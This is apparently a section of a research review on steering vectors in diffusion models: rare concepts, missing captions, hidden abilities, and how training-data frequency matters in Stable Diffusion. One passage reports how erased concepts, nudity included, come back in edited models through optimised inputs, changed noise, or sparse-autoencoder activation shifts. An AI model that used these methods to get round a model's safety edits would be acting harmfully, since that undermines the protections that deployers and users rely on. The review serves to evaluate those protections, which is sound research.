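They tried to generate each combination with a prompt, with a vector added to the encoded prompt (steering in prompt space), and with a vector added in h-space. They optimised both kinds of vector on images of the target, as Li and colleagues did, and trained no linear classifier. Their failures are still evidence about classifiers, because if even the best fixed shift at a layer can't produce a concept, a classifier's normal vector at that layer can't either. Their successes are weaker evidence, since a classifier may miss a shift that optimisation finds.

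With the balanced training set, prompts and prompt-space steering both scored above 90%. Steering in h-space worked less well the more attributes it had to change, so in most of the later tests the starting prompt already described the target, and the vector only had to add what the prompt failed to produce.

#### Rare concepts

For the target "a red triangle behind a green square", they reduced the share of training images with a red shape at the back, which was originally a third, and kept the total number of images about the same. Reachability fell slowly until the share reached about 1%, and steeply below that. That 1% was about 540 images, or 30 for each combination with a red shape at the back. Results were similar for the other three attributes.

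Below the threshold, steering usually worked better than prompting. When the training images contained no square at the front, prompts failed, but steering in prompt space still produced the target in more than half of the images. The training images did include squares behind other shapes, and the model could evidently draw them in front too.

Leaving only the target combination out of the training set did much less harm. Prompts usually still produced that combination, because the model had seen all four attributes in other pictures.

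#### Concepts missing from the captions

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues then removed attributes from the captions and left the images unchanged. For example, removing the colour of the back shape left the caption "a triangle behind a green square". When the captions gave fewer than two of the four attributes, average reachability fell below 30%, even with steering. The models drew the captioned attributes correctly but did little better than chance on the missing ones.

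They found the same pattern in models trained on 16,000 CelebA portraits with captions for gender and hats. When the captions omitted one attribute, reachability was about 50%, which is chance level. But they optimised these steering vectors for only 11 steps, against 5,000 for the shapes, so a longer optimisation might have succeeded.

Missing captions are a reason to doubt that a usable direction exists, but they don't rule one out. Kwon, Haas and their colleagues steered face models that had been trained without any captions.

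#### Concepts that always occur together

In the last test, the back shape was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts could not separate the two attributes, but steering, especially in prompt space, had moderate success in producing blue shapes that weren't circles and circles that weren't blue. The single "blue circle" activation described above is therefore possible but not inevitable. These models were also trained on red and green triangles and squares in every combination, which may have taught them that colour and shape can vary separately.

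Adding images of blue triangles and squares quickly made those shapes reachable. It also made red and green circles somewhat easier to reach, although the training set still contained none at the back.

### Abilities that appear before prompts can use them

An earlier experiment found a similar gap between prompting and steering, and showed when it appears during training. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but none of small blue circles. The models took numbers for colour and size as input instead of a text prompt.

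At intervals during training, Park and colleagues tried to produce small blue circles in three ways. They used the ordinary input, an exaggerated input with a stronger blue, and a change to the embedded input $e$:

$$e'=e+\alpha\,e_{\text{blue}}-\beta\,e_{\text{large}}$$

Here $e_{\text{blue}}$ and $e_{\text{large}}$ are the projections of $e$ onto directions for "blue" and "large". This change acts on the embedded input rather than h-space, so it resembles steering in prompt space.

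Early in training, the models drew something close to one of the three classes they had seen. From about 6,000 weight updates, both the exaggerated input and the changed embedding produced small blue circles in all five runs. The ordinary input began producing them at about 8,000 updates in some runs and never did in others. None of the three methods worked before about 6,000 updates, so the models only became able to draw small blue circles around then.

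Park and colleagues also took models from the middle of training and swapped in the input embedding module from the end of training. In some runs, the ordinary input then began to produce the combination at about the same point in training as the other two methods. This suggests that the U-Net learned to draw the combination before the embedding module learned to turn the ordinary input into a signal that makes the U-Net draw it.

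The researchers tried several strengths of each intervention, which somewhat favours the interventions in the comparison but can't explain consistent success in five runs. The result is also stronger evidence of a hidden ability than an optimised steering vector is, because Park and colleagues used no pictures of small blue circles. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted thousands of numbers to pictures of the target, so their vectors could add information that the model lacked.

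In a test on CelebA, researchers trained a model on images of men with hats, men without hats and women without hats, leaving out women with hats. The ordinary input never produced a woman with a hat within 2 million updates, but changing the embedding began to produce them at around 500,000.

Incomplete captions widened the gap. In another training set, the captions for half of the red triangles left out the colour. Ordinary requests for a blue triangle still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 updates, while the exaggerated input reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000.

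### Concepts that ordinary prompts don't show

If prompts for a concept never produce it, the model may not have learned it, or it may have learned it in a form that those prompts don't activate. We can't tell which from the images alone. Even if every training image of a combination of concepts is removed, a model may still generate the combination from concepts it learned separately, as Park and colleagues' models did with "small" and "blue". Friedrich and colleagues suggested the same explanation for the unsafe images from their filtered model.

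The same doubt applies to deliberate suppression. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that make a model avoid a concept from methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it. Many edited models that passed tests with ordinary prompts still produced the concept when given an optimised input or a partly finished picture. The models that best resisted these inputs also tended to lose more of their ability to draw unrelated concepts.

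*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) points out that a prompt that seems safe in a first test may bring the erased concept back with different random starting noise. If a concept returned in 1% of images, a test with 50 images would miss it about 60% of the time.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether shifting a model's activations could reveal concepts that remained after erasure. They applied six weight-based erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and studied 67 method-concept pairs in which ordinary prompts no longer produced the concept. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features whose response to the concept weakened after the edit, then added a fixed combination of these features to the edited model's activations without changing the prompt. This brought the concept back in 40 of the 67 cases, including 26 of the 28 involving objects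 or nudity.

They also compared this combination with other directions of the same length. The table gives the share of images in which a detector found the concept, for one of their two ways of choosing layers.

| Direction added | All | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos | Nudity | Cases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected sparse features | 40% | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% | 38 |
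| Mean difference | 20% | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% | 23 |
| Linear classifier (CAV) | 5% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 6% | 4 |
| Features of another concept | 4% | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 5 |

The classifier's direction did hardly better than a direction for the wrong concept, so failing to restore a concept with a CAV is poor evidence that the concept is gone.

The rates are probably too high, because earlier test results influenced some of the choices in the method. In a new test with everything fixed in advance, the shift restored cats in 7 of 48 images from a model edited with UCE, while random features restored none. The shift comes from the unedited model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Recovery therefore shows that the edited model can still draw the concept when something supplies the signal, but it doesn't show how much information about the concept remained after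 the edit.

### From small models to large ones

Small synthetic models let researchers change one property of the training data, keep everything else fixed and repeat the training several times. Researchers can therefore show that scarcity causes a failure, or that a model can have an ability before prompts reveal it, but they can't use these experiments to show how many images a large model needs.

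The 1% threshold doesn't apply to Stable Diffusion. One per cent of its training set would be 23 million images, but Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* that versions 1.1 and 1.5 could imitate a person or an artistic style after training on far fewer. They counted the training images of hundreds of people and artists, and looked for the number at which generated images began to resemble the real ones. That number was 112 for classical artists, 198 for modern artists, 234 for politicians and 364 for celebrities. They compared different people and artists within one model because they estimated that finding the threshold for a single concept by retraining would cost about $10 million.

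The number of images was not the only factor in how well the model imitated a concept. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions named a person or artist showed that concept. One celebrity, Cacee Cobb, had 706 images, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them and the model imitated her poorly. This fits the finding that concepts are harder to learn when they always appear with others.

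Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also tried prompt-space steering in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 200 images of each target. Steering often turned failed pictures of a beaker into recognisable ones. They suggest that beakers were too rare in training, but about 52,000 captions contain the word, far more than the number of images the model needed for a celebrity's face, so scarcity alone seems unlikely to explain the failures. For "a person walking left", steering had little effect and sometimes turned the person to the right. Only 431 captions contain "walking left", compared with over 3.4 million that contain "walking". Attempts to produce a black-and-white rainbow gave mixed results, and some removed the rainbow.

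The simple threshold pattern can also fail in more complicated scenes. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, both much larger than the models above, on scenes with up to ten objects. With 2,000 training images, the models drew the requested number of objects almost perfectly, mostly by memorising the images. Accuracy dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 images and recovered at 100,000. As the researchers left more combinations out of training, the models also became worse at generating unseen ones, especially for the relative positions of objects. Park and colleagues left out only one combination of four, so hidden abilities may be less common when the training data has larger gaps.

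None of these experiments measured how the accuracy or effect of a linear classifier's direction depends on the diffusion model's training data. The closest evidence comes from language models. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear map could approximate how a model gets from one term of a relation to the other, such as from a country to its capital. The approximation worked consistently once the two terms had appeared together in the training text about 1,000 times on average for a model with 7 billion weights, and about 4,000 times for a model with 1 billion weights from the same family. If diffusion models behave similarly, a threshold measured in a model with 3.7 million weights could be too high for the much larger Stable Diffusion.
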